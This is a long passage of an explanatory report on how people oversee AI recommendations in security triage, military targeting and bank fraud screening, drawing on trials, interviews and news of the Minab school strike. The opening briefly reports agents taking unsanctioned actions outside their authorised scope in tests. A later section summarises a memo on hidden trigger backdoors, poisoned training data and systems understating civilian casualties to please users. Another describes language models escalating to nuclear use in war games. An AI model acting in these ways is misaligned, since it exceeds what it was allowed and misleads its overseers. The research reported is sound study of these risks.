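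In Rabanser and colleagues' customer-service test, which checked for violations such as unauthorised changes and wrong payments, the most recent models had markedly lower violation rates. Serious violations were rare, and incorrect charges or refunds were the most common problem. But rare failures can still prevent a release. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

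The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in August 2026 that agents in its own tests took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (8%), with 19 such actions in total. The agents had internet access, and the safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous activity, were off, so the rate may not apply to a product with its normal protections. At that rate, a single test run would include no unsanctioned action 92% of the time. Ten independent runs would have a 57% chance of including at least one, and a tester would need about 35 runs for a 95% chance.

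## What people do with a wrong recommendation

Many organisations guard against AI errors by having a person approve the system's recommendations. This works only if the person notices when a recommendation is wrong and is willing to overrule it. Two recent experiments measured how often people do this by giving them deliberately wrong advice.

### Relying too much or too little

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) describes two forms of automation bias. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, for example by isolating a healthy server because an agent flagged it as compromised. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no warning. Accepting a triage agent's false "harmless" verdict has features of both, since the analyst follows wrong advice and, as a result, nobody acts.

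People can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject a machine's advice even when they have evidence that it is more reliable than they are. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Warning people to distrust the machine could therefore keep them from following bad advice but also make them reject more good advice, so a useful experiment has to include both.

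### A trial with planted errors

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025), who works for Microsoft, tested a Microsoft agent that sorts emails reported by employees as possible phishing (attempts to trick them into giving something away). The 167 participants were professional security analysts from outside Microsoft, and each classified 25 emails as malicious or not.

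Bono randomly assigned analysts to three groups. The 52 in the control group saw the emails in random order with no mention of AI. The 56 in the "aware" group saw the agent's verdict on each email and a short explanation, with the emails it had flagged as malicious first. The 59 in the "blind" group saw the emails in the same order as the aware group, but they saw no verdicts and did not know that an AI was involved. Pay depended on speed and accuracy, with four accuracy points for recognising a malicious email and one for a harmless one.

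The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Experts judged 11 of them malicious. The agent classified all 93 correctly, which left no errors to study, so Bono planted some. To create a miss, he took a malicious email, changed the verdict to "not malicious" and attached an explanation that suited a similar harmless email. For example, he paired a message impersonating Microsoft 365 with the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 email.

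Each analyst's queue of 25 emails contained two planted errors, one missed attack and one false alarm. The agent was right about the other 23 emails, four of which were malicious. Bono told the aware group that the agent's "malicious" verdicts were right about 80% of the time and its "not malicious" verdicts about 95%, which matched the agent's accuracy in the queue.

The table shows how often the analysts gave the same answer as the agent. The control group never saw the agent's verdicts, so its figures show how often analysts would have given that answer anyway.

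| Agent's verdict | Aware group gave the same answer | Control group gave the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | 88% | 82% |
| "Malicious", planted error | 54% | 48% |
| "Not malicious", correct | 86% | 65% |
| "Not malicious", planted error | 46% | 17% |

Analysts missed 46% of malicious emails when they saw a false "not malicious" verdict from the agent, compared with 17% in the control group. They were not significantly more likely to accept a false "malicious" verdict. Bono concludes that analysts did not accept the agent's "malicious" verdicts without checking them, and notes that the aware group spent 53% longer on malicious emails than the control group.

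Each analyst saw only one planted miss, so the 46% is about 26 people out of 56, and the 17% is about nine out of 52. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The result for false alarms is less certain, because a study with groups this size could easily miss a rise of 10 or 20 percentage points. The control group also called 48% of the planted false alarms malicious, compared with 35% of the other harmless emails, so the planted ones probably looked suspicious to begin with.

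The verdict may not explain the whole gap in missed attacks either. In the aware group's queue, the planted miss always came after the five flagged emails, among 19 harmless ones, where analysts may have been paying less attention. The blind group saw the same order without the verdicts, so its results could have separated the effect of the verdicts from the effect of the order. But Bono compares only the aware and control groups on the planted errors.

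Some of the analysts' deference was reasonable. They knew that 95% of the "not malicious" verdicts were right, so it made sense to want stronger evidence before disagreeing. The verdicts also helped them recognise harmless emails. Across the 20 emails that the agent judged harmless, the average analyst in the aware group raised four fewer false alarms than one in the control group and missed 0.29 more attacks. That trade is worthwhile only if a missed attack is less than about 14 times as harmful as a false alarm. The trial's scoring rewarded deference because it treated a missed attack as only four times as bad, but many SOCs would set that ratio far higher.

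### Should an agent close emails that nobody has read?

From the trial's results, Bono also calculated that the agent could help analysts find up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute of their time. This assumes that the agent closes every email it judges harmless, that analysts read only the rest, and that the agent makes no mistakes, as was the case on the original 93 emails. The figure fell to 3.1 when Bono instead assumed that the agent had 80% precision and recall and that 20% of the emails were malicious. In both cases, about 83% of the gain came from analysts not reading the closed emails, and the rest came from the agent's verdicts and explanations.

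At the time of the trial, Microsoft's product already automatically closed emails that the agent judged "not malicious". Bono argues that the results support this, because analysts tend to agree with that verdict anyway, so having them read the emails adds little protection. His own figures suggest that it adds more than a little. Of 100 malicious emails that the agent wrongly judges harmless, unaided analysts would miss about 17, analysts who see the verdict would miss about 46, and a team relying on automatic closure would miss all 100.

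The agent's correct flags could offset some of this. The next table applies the trial's rates to 500 malicious emails. An agent with 80% recall would flag 400 of them.

| Workflow | Missed among the 400 flagged | Missed among the 100 judged harmless | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts work without the agent | 72 | 17 | 89 |
| Analysts read every email and see the verdicts | 48 | 46 | 94 |
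| Agent closes "harmless" emails and analysts read the rest | 48 | 100 | 148 |

Showing the verdicts barely changes the total number of misses, because the misses the agent prevents in one group of emails nearly offset those it causes in the other. Automatic closure adds 54 misses. At these rates, the agent would need a recall of about 93% for automatic closure to match unaided analysts. Bono reports that Microsoft's internal measurements of recall on large samples were close to the 80% used in the trial, though he expects the agent to improve.

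The best argument for automatic closure is that analysts' time is scarce. At the trial's average reading times, checking the 20 emails that the agent judged harmless would take about 37 minutes and catch the planted miss about half the time, so each extra attack caught would take more than an hour. Among the five flagged emails, analysts found an attack about every four minutes. A team with a backlog should therefore read the flagged emails first. After that, finding one more attack may be well worth an hour. The team could also recheck a sample of the closed emails, preferably without showing analysts the agent's verdict.

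Bono also points out that overall recall under automatic closure did not differ significantly from the control group's. Recall averaged 70% with automatic closure and 79% in the control group, and the estimated drop was 4 points after adjusting for the analysts' experience. But a range calculated from the reported p-value of 0.497 runs from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about 8, so the data don't rule out a real loss. The trial was too small to determine whether recall would stay within about three points of manual work, which was one of its stated questions.

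### Army cadets and the public

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to judge whether aircraft in a series of pictures belonged to their own side or the enemy. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to compare each aircraft's wings and tail with a guide. After each answer, they usually received a recommendation, described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could then keep or change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. All 702 were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

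In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right and this mistake was impossible. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice, and adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores, they estimated 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

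The researchers suggest West Point's military and AI training may explain the difference, but they did not test any training. The cadets were already better at the task, scoring 77% in practice rounds compared with 52% for the public. They also took the test three years later, after AI tools had become much more familiar. The analysis adjusted for practice scores and AI background, and neither predicted who would follow wrong advice, which is some evidence against the idea that learning about AI made the difference.

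Across all rounds, the cadets changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% of trials) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6%). The description made little difference to the public. In this experiment it was unrelated to whether the advice was right, although giving more weight to a well-tested system is sensible in real life. Cadets were about as likely to change their answers for a human adviser (6.1%) as for an AI (6.5%), so some of what looks like automation bias may be a general tendency to accept advice.

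Both groups failed to switch to the AI's correct advice in about 45% of trials, which Kahn and colleagues count as algorithm aversion. That figure is probably much too high because, judging by the number of trials, it appears to include people whose first answer was already right and who had no reason to switch. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, because participants could change their answers only when they received advice.

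### How analysts use AI at work

Studies without planted errors tend to report better results for AI. In *Beyond the Hype* (2025), the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, randomly assigned 148 analysts to investigate the same two alerts with either a product called Dropzone AI or ordinary tools. The group with AI finished 45% faster on one alert and 61% faster on the other, and the report describes it as 22% to 29% more accurate.

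The claimed 22–29% gain in accuracy is hard to interpret because it doesn't match the reported accuracy rates. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives rates of 97% with AI and 86% without it for one alert, and 85% and 81% for the other, which are relative gains of about 13% and 5%. Dropzone AI's *CSA Benchmark Study* describes the 22–29% as a greater likelihood of reaching the correct conclusion, but that doesn't explain the mismatch.

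Dropzone also had an interest in the result. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) says the company is a corporate member that supported the project but had no influence on its content. Dropzone AI (2025) calls the study independent but says it released the research "in partnership with" the alliance.

None of these accounts mentions errors deliberately planted in the AI's output, so the study can't show what analysts do when the AI is wrong. It also used only alerts that had already passed triage, whereas the most dangerous misses are alerts that never reach an analyst. Both groups reported almost the same confidence in their findings, which Virtualization Review takes as a sign that the AI created no false assurance. But an analyst who accepts an AI's wrong answer may feel no more confident than one who reached a right answer alone.

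In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) report a field study of an agent they built to investigate alerts and draft reports. Experienced analysts at a university SOC used it on real alerts for four months. The study examined 108 alerts in detail. The analysts lowered 8 of the agent's 30 "malicious" verdicts to "uncertain" or "benign" and changed none of its 38 "benign" verdicts.

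This resembles the Microsoft trial, where analysts were more easily misled by false reassurance than by false alarms. The code-auditing model in Liu and Gao's experiment similarly disputed most false alarms but few false assurances. In the university's case, however, the researchers did not independently check the closures, so all 38 "benign" verdicts may have been right. The analysts also chose which alerts to give the agent, and may have picked ones they expected it to handle well.

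The analysts also removed the agent's expressions of uncertainty from 26 of the final reports, often with good reason. For example, one rule kept flagging a type of network tunnel, and the agent lacked the analysts' knowledge that students commonly set up such tunnels for their own devices. But a supervisor who reads only the final report would not know that the agent had expressed uncertainty.

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 security operations centre (SOC) practitioners at 17 organisations, held between January 2025 and April 2026. Earlier studies of SOCs had found that false alarms were a major concern, but these practitioners worried more about missing an attack because someone trusted a model too much. One security chief said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." Over-reliance received the highest risk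 rating in almost all the interviews, ahead of invented facts, bias, data leaks and drift. The researchers chose those five risks, so the ranking may leave out others that practitioners would have put near the top.

A SOC manager described how over-reliance might develop. People use the model, it works, and at some point they skip a check because that is easier. They skip it again, and eventually the model makes most of the decisions without anyone agreeing to it. Others blamed over-reliance on inexperience, heavy workloads and fatigue, or said analysts feel less responsible for a decision they share with an AI. A few admitted they didn't always check a model's output.

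These are perceptions from interviews, which don't measure how many attacks anyone missed. Some practitioners said only experts can reliably spot a model's mistakes, while others said models are most useful to junior staff. So the analysts most likely to rely on an agent may be the least able to correct it.

Most of the practitioners thought that models should lean towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. The Microsoft trial partly supports this, since seeing a "malicious" verdict did not significantly increase analysts' mistakes. But the analysts still agreed with about half of the planted false alarms, so a human check would not catch all of such a model's errors.

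### Which remedies have evidence

Asking analysts to decide before they see the advice is a promising remedy, because the control group in the Microsoft trial missed far fewer of the planted attacks. Everyone in the West Point experiment decided first, and some still switched to a wrong answer. No group saw the advice first, so the experiment can't show how much the order helped.

Deciding before seeing the AI's verdict might add little time where analysts already read every email. In the Microsoft trial, seeing the verdicts reduced the average time for all 25 emails only from 57 minutes to 50, a difference that could have been due to chance. Deciding first would lose most of the time that automatic closure saves.

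Analysts are more willing to use an agent when they can clearly see the evidence behind its answers. In the university SOC, analysts brought only three alerts to the agent in its first four weeks. Banstola and colleagues then had a separate program take screenshots of the pages the agent had consulted, such as a reputation service's entry for an internet address. In the last four weeks, analysts used the agent on 48% of alerts, though other changes to the agent may have contributed.

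The screenshots also made some claims easier to check, because the language model wrote the report's text but could not alter the images. The study does not show whether the screenshots helped analysts catch more errors. A genuine screenshot of a search that returned nothing could even make a wrong closure more convincing.

Written explanations look less promising. The aware group in the Microsoft trial had an explanation for every planted miss and still accepted nearly half of the misses. One engineer told Thurner and colleagues that a model can produce persuasive arguments even when it is wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs prompt people to verify the advice independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

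Practice with known errors would let analysts see how an agent fails and how often they accept its errors. A SOC could create practice cases as Bono did, by attaching a false verdict and a plausible explanation to a real malicious email. None of these studies tested whether such practice reduces missed attacks. Knowing the error rate was not enough in the Microsoft trial, where analysts knew that about one in 20 "not malicious" verdicts was wrong.

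A better agent would make fewer errors, but the remaining ones could be harder to notice. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Analysts who rarely see an agent make a mistake also have few chances to learn what its mistakes look like.

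## Military decision support

Discovering that a recommendation was wrong is often harder for military staff than for security analysts. An analyst can usually check the logs, but a strike may destroy the evidence, and nobody can replay a battle to see how another plan would have gone. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) lists proposed uses of AI that range from mapping enemy forces to forecasting the outcome of combat. Three tasks in that range differ in how they fail and in how much of the answer staff can check.

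| Task | What goes in | What comes out | Can staff check the answer in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects | Images, video, radar or sound | A label, such as "tank", and a position | Often, with a second look or another sensor, unless the object seems about to attack |
| Nominating targets | Sensor data, intercepted messages, databases and reports | A ranked list of people or places to attack | Only if they have a separate, current source and time to consult it |
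| Advising on courses of action | A picture of the situation, the forces available and the commander's aim | One or more plans, often ranked | Distances and supplies, yes; the enemy's response, no |

Vendors often combine these tasks in one product, so a mistake in an early task can cause errors in later ones. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a hypothetical system that ranks targets, estimates the harm to nearby civilians, and then matches each target with an aircraft and a weapon. If the system mistakes a civilian building for a barracks, its estimate of civilian harm will also be wrong.

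### Why commanders want them

Users argue for these systems on grounds of speed and volume. The main American system, the Maven Smart System made by the software company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff find and rank targets. Kahn and colleagues report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to cut targeting time by a factor of 100. Twenty people matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war with Iran, Maven reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. This speed matters when a target such as a missile launcher may move before a slower staff can identify it.

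People also make serious targeting mistakes without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The director of the CIA told Congress that the agency had picked the wrong building and that military databases still listed the embassy at its old address. A system that compared those databases with newer sources might have prevented the strike.

The figures for Maven cover time and staffing, not the share of targets that were wrong. Working faster also produces more errors if accuracy stays the same. If 99% of target records are correct, a staff will approve an average of one wrong target in 100 approvals and ten in 1,000.

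### Recognising objects, and the Patriot shootings

Ordinary testing suits a system that recognises vehicles, because testers can show it images whose contents they know and count the errors. In *From Reliability to Fit*, a commentary published by the US Army War College, Pfaff (2026) accepts accurate and repeatable results as the right standard for such systems, because operators can in principle verify an identification and retrain a faulty model.

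Test images have to resemble the place where the army will fight. Probasco and colleagues note that a model that finds flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) puts Maven's accuracy at recognising objects at roughly 60%. In 2024, Bloomberg reported a similar figure for tanks, compared with 84% for human analysts, so the 60% figure may not describe the current software.

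Even when a system has been tested correctly, it can give operators a wrong label, and they may have only seconds to decide what to do with it. The best-documented case is from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot air-defence missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The case predates modern machine learning, and Patriot classified objects on its radar using fixed rules about how they moved.

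The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the shooting down of the Tornado, published in 2004, found that the Patriot software had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The software's criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles worldwide, not just those that Iraq might have had. The battery sent an electronic request for identification and got no answer, probably because the Tornado's identification equipment had failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

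The crew had little basis for questioning the label. Their main communications equipment had not arrived, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace that other units had. Their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than false alarms. The missing reply seemed to confirm the classification because a missile would not reply, but a friendly aircraft with broken equipment would not have replied either. The triage agents described earlier made a similar mistake when they treated a search that returned nothing as evidence.

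Such an accident was more likely because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot had engaged nine ballistic missiles during a campaign in which coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. If each sortie had passed a battery once, an error rate of one in 10,000 would have produced about four false identifications. The board also found that Patriot was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more control.

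### Nominating targets

A target nomination is harder to verify because it often depends on an inference about what a person does or how an organisation uses a building. Wood and colleagues describe two Israeli systems. Lavender gives people a risk score based on data such as their phone contacts, social media connections and frequent changes of address, and ranks them as possible targets. Gospel does similar work for buildings, tunnels and other structures, using drone footage, intercepted messages and surveillance data. Israel says a person must approve every strike.

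Testers can't tell from a picture whether someone who often moves house is a fighter or a refugee. They need a list of people whose status they know, and that list may come from the same intelligence used to train the system. The risk score, like many alert scores, may also not be a real probability, which makes it hard to choose a sensible cut-off.

Accounts differ on how much of the resulting harm comes from the software. Early press reports said operators had only seconds to review Lavender's nominations. Kahn and colleagues think this is probably wrong, and attribute Israel's use of the system to the confidence levels its commanders accepted. If they are right, a more accurate system would not remove the problem, because commanders could still accept too low a confidence level.

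Wood and colleagues point out that a system that only processes intelligence can make the same mistake as one that nominates targets. The consequences differ because a nomination brings the mistake closer to a strike and lets people hand the system the decision about whom to attack. In practice the two uses are hard to separate, because a wrong entry in an intelligence database can become a nomination without anyone making a new judgement about it.

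### The school strike in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, a strike hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, southern Iran. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, attributes the attack to US Central Command and puts the toll at more than 150 people, including at least 123 children.

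Officials have confirmed little publicly about AI's role. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said that AI systems helped his staff process large amounts of information quickly and that people made the final decisions about what to strike and when. In October, a Pentagon official said only that the inquiry, which began in March, was continuing. Bloomberg's sources said that it had been nearly complete for months and that advisers to the defence secretary wanted to hold the report until after the November elections. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cited a CNN report that the military had delayed an intelligence review related to the strike.

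The detailed account therefore comes from unnamed officials who described the inquiry's findings to Bloomberg. According to the summary in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (The New Indian Express), the site had once been part of a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed it as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images showed walls, separate entrances and a playground that had appeared years earlier. An analyst noticed some of the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database.

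The old classification then entered Maven, which staff were using to combine intelligence and prioritise targets. Intelligence staff, image specialists, lawyers and commanders reviewed the proposed target, and confidence in the classification stayed high. They had to assess more than 1,000 possible targets within days because negotiations had collapsed shortly before the attack. Central Command had also cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from that team reviewed the site.

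The officials also said some staff relied too heavily on Maven. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that these staff expected the software to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. If so, they made an error of omission. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. A source told Bloomberg that the company has since built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies.

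These accounts do not establish that Maven chose the school or that it was supposed to detect old records. Over-reliance on AI remains an allegation until the Pentagon publishes its report, and the several outlets that repeated it relied on the same Bloomberg investigation. Separately, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in a second strike. The mission's report is not binding, and this finding does not depend on what the software did.

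If the account of the old database entry is right, more reviewers would have helped little, because they would all have relied on the same entry and could all have missed the mistake. One person who had access to the analyst's 2019 note, or time to look at a recent image without knowing the official classification, would have been a better safeguard.

### Advising on a course of action

The standard used to judge a vehicle classifier works less well for a planning assistant. Pfaff borrows a distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer that more data can help find, and mysteries, which do not. Identifying a vehicle is a puzzle, while predicting an enemy's intentions is a mystery. Even the outcome may not show whether the advice was good, because the best available plan can fail and a plan based on a false pattern can succeed.

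Probasco and colleagues compare prediction in war with weather forecasting. Forecasters have long records, good instruments and well-understood physical laws, but can forecast reliably only about a week ahead. Military planners have far less data about human decisions in war. Research they cite found that few tactical or operational models, other than those based on physics, have ever been adequately validated.

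Pfaff proposes judging the whole team of people and machines by its "fit" with its surroundings. Commanders would ask whether the team notices what matters, produces plausible explanations, and revises them when events prove them wrong. This is a sensible description of good staff work, but Pfaff doesn't offer a way to measure fit or a score below which a commander should stop using a system. He compares the standard to the one a predator has to meet, which is to catch enough prey to survive. That may be acceptable for a reconnaissance plan, where a failure wastes time, but not for choosing which buildings to bomb.

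Ordinary reliability tests are still useful for parts of a plan. Staff can check whether the aircraft have enough fuel, whether the weapon is in stock, and whether the route crosses a forbidden area. Even when nobody knows the right answer, they can repeat or reword the question to see whether the system's answer changes. If it recommends a blockade once and a withdrawal the next time, the commander knows not to rely on either recommendation.

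### What war games have found

Researchers have tried to study the military advice language models give by having them play through invented crises. The 2024 experiments used models that are now several generations old. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five models each run eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five showed some escalation, often through arms races, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. Changes in escalation were hard to predict from one turn to the next.

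That experiment had no human players, so it could not show whether people would have been calmer. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but differed significantly on particular actions, and could be more aggressive. Also in 2024, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth let models give free-form answers and measured how much the meaning changed between them. The answers were inconsistent, and rewording a question without changing its meaning could alter them even with random sampling turned off.

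More recent models have shown the same problem. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another as leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and an action, which could differ from the signal. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the 21 games, but all-out nuclear attack was rare. No model chose to give way, although the rules allowed it.

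Payne found that GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when the game had a fixed end. Testing it only without a deadline would have given a misleading picture of its behaviour. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list escalation under time pressure as a risk, citing research on simulated nuclear crises.

The 95% figure comes from games in which the models played leaders trying to win. It does not estimate the chance that a model would recommend nuclear war to a real government, whose leader could reject the advice. The games also had a fixed end, so a reckless player would not face consequences after the game ended, and some of the escalation may be a reasonable response to the rules. A model may also treat an obvious game differently from a real request. Escalation is not always a mistake, because a credible threat can sometimes prevent an attack.

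Researchers can use a simulated crisis to test how sensitive a model's advice is by changing only the deadline, the wording or the country names. If the recommendation reverses, the test has revealed a weakness in the model, whether or not the scenario is realistic. It is much harder to infer from consistent advice in a simulation that the model's advice would be sound in a real crisis.

### Other failure modes and proposed remedies

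Rosen and Anderson-Samways divide the technical failures into two groups. In the first, an adversary corrupts the training data, feeds the system false sensor readings, or plants hidden behaviour that begins only when a trigger appears. In the second, nobody interferes, but the system pursues something other than what its operators want. It might rank easily confirmed targets above important ones because training rewarded confirmation, or understate civilian casualties because its users prefer low estimates. A system trained to follow existing doctrine might also perform badly against an enemy with unfamiliar tactics.

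These technical failures have appeared in experiments with advanced models, and the memo claims only that they could plausibly affect military systems. The institutional failures it lists, such as over-trust and the loss of skills through disuse, have a longer record outside the laboratory, including the Patriot crew's trust in a wrong classification.

CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, puts more weight on whether a system suits the task at all. It warns about three things:

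- **Scope.** A system may fail in conditions unlike its training data, and a flexible one may tempt people to use it for tasks that nobody tested.
- **Data.** Records of real combat are scarce, and the enemy tries to deceive the sensors that produce them.
- **People.** A language model can present false information confidently, and an organisation may rush a decision because the software makes it look easy.

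Both groups recommend training, and their other proposals complement each other. CSET wants commanders to set when, where and in what circumstances their units may use a system. Operators involved in lethal operations would have to pass examinations, and units would renew their certification regularly. Each unit would also have an officer to record and report AI errors, as the services already do for other accidents. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want more spending on tests under time pressure, purchasing standards for reliability, and a named person accountable for each engagement that involves AI.

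The memo proposes that operators carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage, but the Minab target reportedly went through several reviews, so the rule would need to specify what separate evidence each reviewer must consult. The memo also proposes keeping readable records of a model's reasoning. These would help investigators, although the written reasoning may not match the process that produced the answer. CSET's incident reports address a more basic gap, since without them nobody outside the operation can calculate an error rate.

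### American rules on testing and human judgement

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last revised in 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and to go through realistic testing before use. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the directive does not cover systems that analyse intelligence, recommend targets or rank plans. It treats a weapon that selects its own target as a special risk, but not software that selects a target and shows it to a person for approval. Their memo recommends extending the directive to such software.

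Policy in 2026 has mostly favoured faster adoption. The Department of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Department, published an AI strategy on 9 January that aims to put new commercial models into service within 30 days of their public release. That leaves little time to test a model in the conditions where soldiers will use it. Section 1533 of Congress's defence act for the 2026 financial year provides for a team to assess AI models and develop a standard framework for doing so. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want more money for testing until that framework is ready.

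*The AI Danger In the Making* (2026), a statement from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), urges Congress to prohibit AI in defence and other critical work unless developers have tested it in the setting where it will be used and shown that people can detect and correct its errors. The statement also criticises the government for cutting off the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models. To support its claim that AI is unsafe for fully autonomous operation, the statement cites a study by Rabanser and colleagues, which tested AI on research tasks and customer service. The study's findings support the demand for military testing but can't be used to predict the results of that testing.

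Congress may also force the release of the Minab findings. The House committee's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee its final report within 30 days of declaring the investigation complete, and the Senate's draft has similar language. The Pentagon has not yet made that declaration, and negotiators were still working on a joint text in October.

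## Fraud screening and trading in finance

A bank usually learns more about its mistakes than an army does, because customers who lose money complain. But the complaints can take weeks to arrive, and they concern only the payments the bank allowed. A trading firm may see its losses almost at once, but by then they can reach hundreds of millions of dollars.

Many financial firms already use AI for this work. Solicitors Journal's *Governing AI across the financial services sector* reports that 33% of British firms in a 2024 Bank of England survey used AI against fraud, 20% against money laundering and 11% for algorithmic trading. The Bank repeated the survey in 2026 with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 firms that answered the full survey had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried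 out.

### From a score to a blocked payment

A fraud model scores each payment by comparing the amount, recipient, device and time with the customer's past behaviour, and may have less than a second to do so. The bank lets payments with low scores through and blocks those with very high scores. It holds the rest while it checks with the customer or has an investigator review the case.

The right threshold for blocking a payment depends on the payment's size. Suppose wrongly blocking a payment costs the bank £10 in staff time and lost goodwill, and missing a fraud costs it the full amount. By the same cost rule as for security alerts, the bank should block a £100 payment if the chance of fraud is above 9%, and a £5,000 payment if it is above 0.2%.

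Criminals can exploit a threshold that depends on payment size by splitting a large payment into smaller ones. If a £1,000 payment has a 5% chance of being fraudulent, the bank should block it, because the threshold at that size is 1%. Ten £100 payments with the same 5% chance would all go through, because the threshold is higher for smaller payments. The model therefore has to add up related payments instead of judging each one alone. Criminals also see at once whether a payment has succeeded, so they can try different amounts until one works. Intruders on a company's network can rarely tell so clearly whether the SOC has closed an alert.

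Money laundering is hard to spot in a single payment because each transfer may look ordinary. Banks therefore look for patterns over days or weeks, such as an account that receives money from many strangers and is empty by the same evening. By the time a rule or model raises an alert, the money has often left the account. An investigator then closes the alert or opens a case, and the bank reports any suspicions to the authorities.

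### Answers that arrive late or never

To evaluate a fraud model, a bank needs labels, which are records of whether each payment was fraudulent. Most labels for missed fraud come from customers who dispute a payment, often after reading a statement.

Suppose criminals attempt 3,000 payments in a month, and the bank blocks 2,000 of them. Two weeks later, customers have reported only 300 of the 1,000 that got through. The bank seems to have stopped 2,000 out of 2,300, or 87%, but the true figure is 67%. If the bank retrains its fraud model then, the other 700 frauds go into the training data as legitimate payments.

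The bank can wait for more reports, but then the model learns only from old fraud. The bank can also correct for the delay. If 30% of reports usually arrive within two weeks, and the bank has 300 by then, it can expect about 1,000 in total. This estimate will be too low for a new kind of scam that victims are slower to recognise. Someone who has put her savings into a fake investment may not discover it for months, and until then the bank's figures will understate fraud.

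Blocked payments are a different problem, because the bank may never find out whether it was right to block them. A blocked payment causes no loss, so there is nothing to dispute. Some customers call to say the payment was genuine, but others use a different card. Even a customer who calls may be mistaken, since scam victims often believe the payment is genuine.

One remedy is to let through a small random sample of the payments that the model would block. If a bank allows 100 of 10,000 such payments and 20 are fraudulent, about 20% of the model's blocks are correct, with a plausible range of 13% to 29%. At £500 each, the 20 frauds would cost £10,000. A bank might accept that loss on card payments it can refund, but it could hardly justify risking a customer's life savings this way.

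Labels for money laundering are even worse, because a bank that reports a suspicion often hears nothing about whether a crime took place. If the bank instead trains a model on its investigators' past decisions, the model learns to predict those decisions, including the mistaken ones.

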